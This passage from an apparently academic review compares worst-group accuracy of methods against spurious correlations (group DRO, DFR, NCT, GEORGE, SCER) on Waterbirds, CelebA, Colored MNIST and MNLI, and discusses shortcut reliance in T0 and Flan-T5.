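| Ordinary training | No | No | 63.3 | 40.3 |

On these figures, the best method without group labels is 1.8 points ahead of group DRO on Waterbirds and 3.2 points behind on CelebA. Both differences are small compared with the gains over ordinary training. NCT's gains come with lower average accuracy, which falls from 97.3% to 92.8% on Waterbirds and from 95.7% to 88.4% on CelebA.

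The labels in the table understate how much information some methods use. DFR trains its last layer on group-labelled validation images, so describing these group labels as validation labels hides their use in training. Methods that need no validation labels can still benefit from a shifted validation set. Waterbirds provides one, as does the version of Colored MNIST that Garg and colleagues use. On this Colored MNIST, GEORGE scored 76.4% and NCT 72.9%, compared with 78.5% for group DRO.

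Garg and colleagues also copied every Waterbirds and CelebA score except their own from earlier papers. This matters because the same method's score can differ widely between papers. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), group DRO scores 78.6% on Waterbirds, 12 points less than in the table above, and ordinary training scores 62.6% on CelebA, 22 points more than in the table. On Waterbirds, NCT is nearly 3 points behind the group DRO score in the table but would be about 9 points ahead of the one in the 2025 paper.

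Park and colleagues' own method, SCER, uses group labels throughout training. It computes the average internal representation of each group and penalises the classifier for relying on differences between groups with the same class. Its settings follow an earlier benchmark. SCER reached 91.2% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA. On MNLI, it scored 76.8%, compared with 76.0% for group DRO, which also uses group labels, and 66.8% for ordinary training, so most of the gain over ordinary training on MNLI comes from having group labels.

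They also replaced the group labels with groups inferred by EIIL. On a version of Colored MNIST, the inferred groups agreed with the true ones more than 95% of the time. Using the inferred groups, SCER reached an average accuracy of 72.6% and Group DRO reached 68.2%. The comparison has no SCER run with true group labels, so it does not show how much accuracy SCER loses when the groups are inferred. It also depends on colour being easier to learn than the real feature, since Lin and colleagues found that EIIL removes the real feature when that one is easier.

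Group labels cannot cover a group that is missing from the training data. When Park and colleagues removed one group from Colored MNIST, worst-group accuracy was 9.7% with ordinary training, 44.1% with group DRO and 59.6% with SCER. Knowing the shortcut still helped because colour and class varied separately in the remaining groups.

### Evidence from larger language models

None of these comparisons tests both known- and unknown-bias methods on a current large language model. The largest model that Ravichander and colleagues debiased was DeBERTa-large, and Park and colleagues used BERT for their text experiments.

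In *Think Twice*, Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) come somewhat closer with T0 and Flan-T5, models trained to follow instructions for many tasks. They measured reliance on seven known shortcuts in question answering, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question. For each shortcut, they split the test questions into two groups by how strongly it applied and compared accuracy between them. To get a cautious estimate, they repeatedly resampled the questions to find a confidence interval for each group's accuracy, then counted only the gap between the intervals.

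Mikula and colleagues tested T0 and Flan-T5 without further training, so those results concern the models' shortcuts, not the effect of debiasing. In their debiasing experiments, lower reliance on a shortcut often came with lower accuracy on other question-answering datasets, and higher reliance sometimes came with large gains. Models trained on different datasets relied on the same shortcuts to a similar extent, so testing a model on another dataset does not necessarily show whether it has stopped using them.

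The methods would also need changes to work with prompted language models. These models may learn shortcuts from pre-training or from a mixture of many tasks, where there is no single labelled training set to divide into groups or to sample for a weak learner. The BERT results therefore do not show how much current models would gain or which kind of method would help them more.
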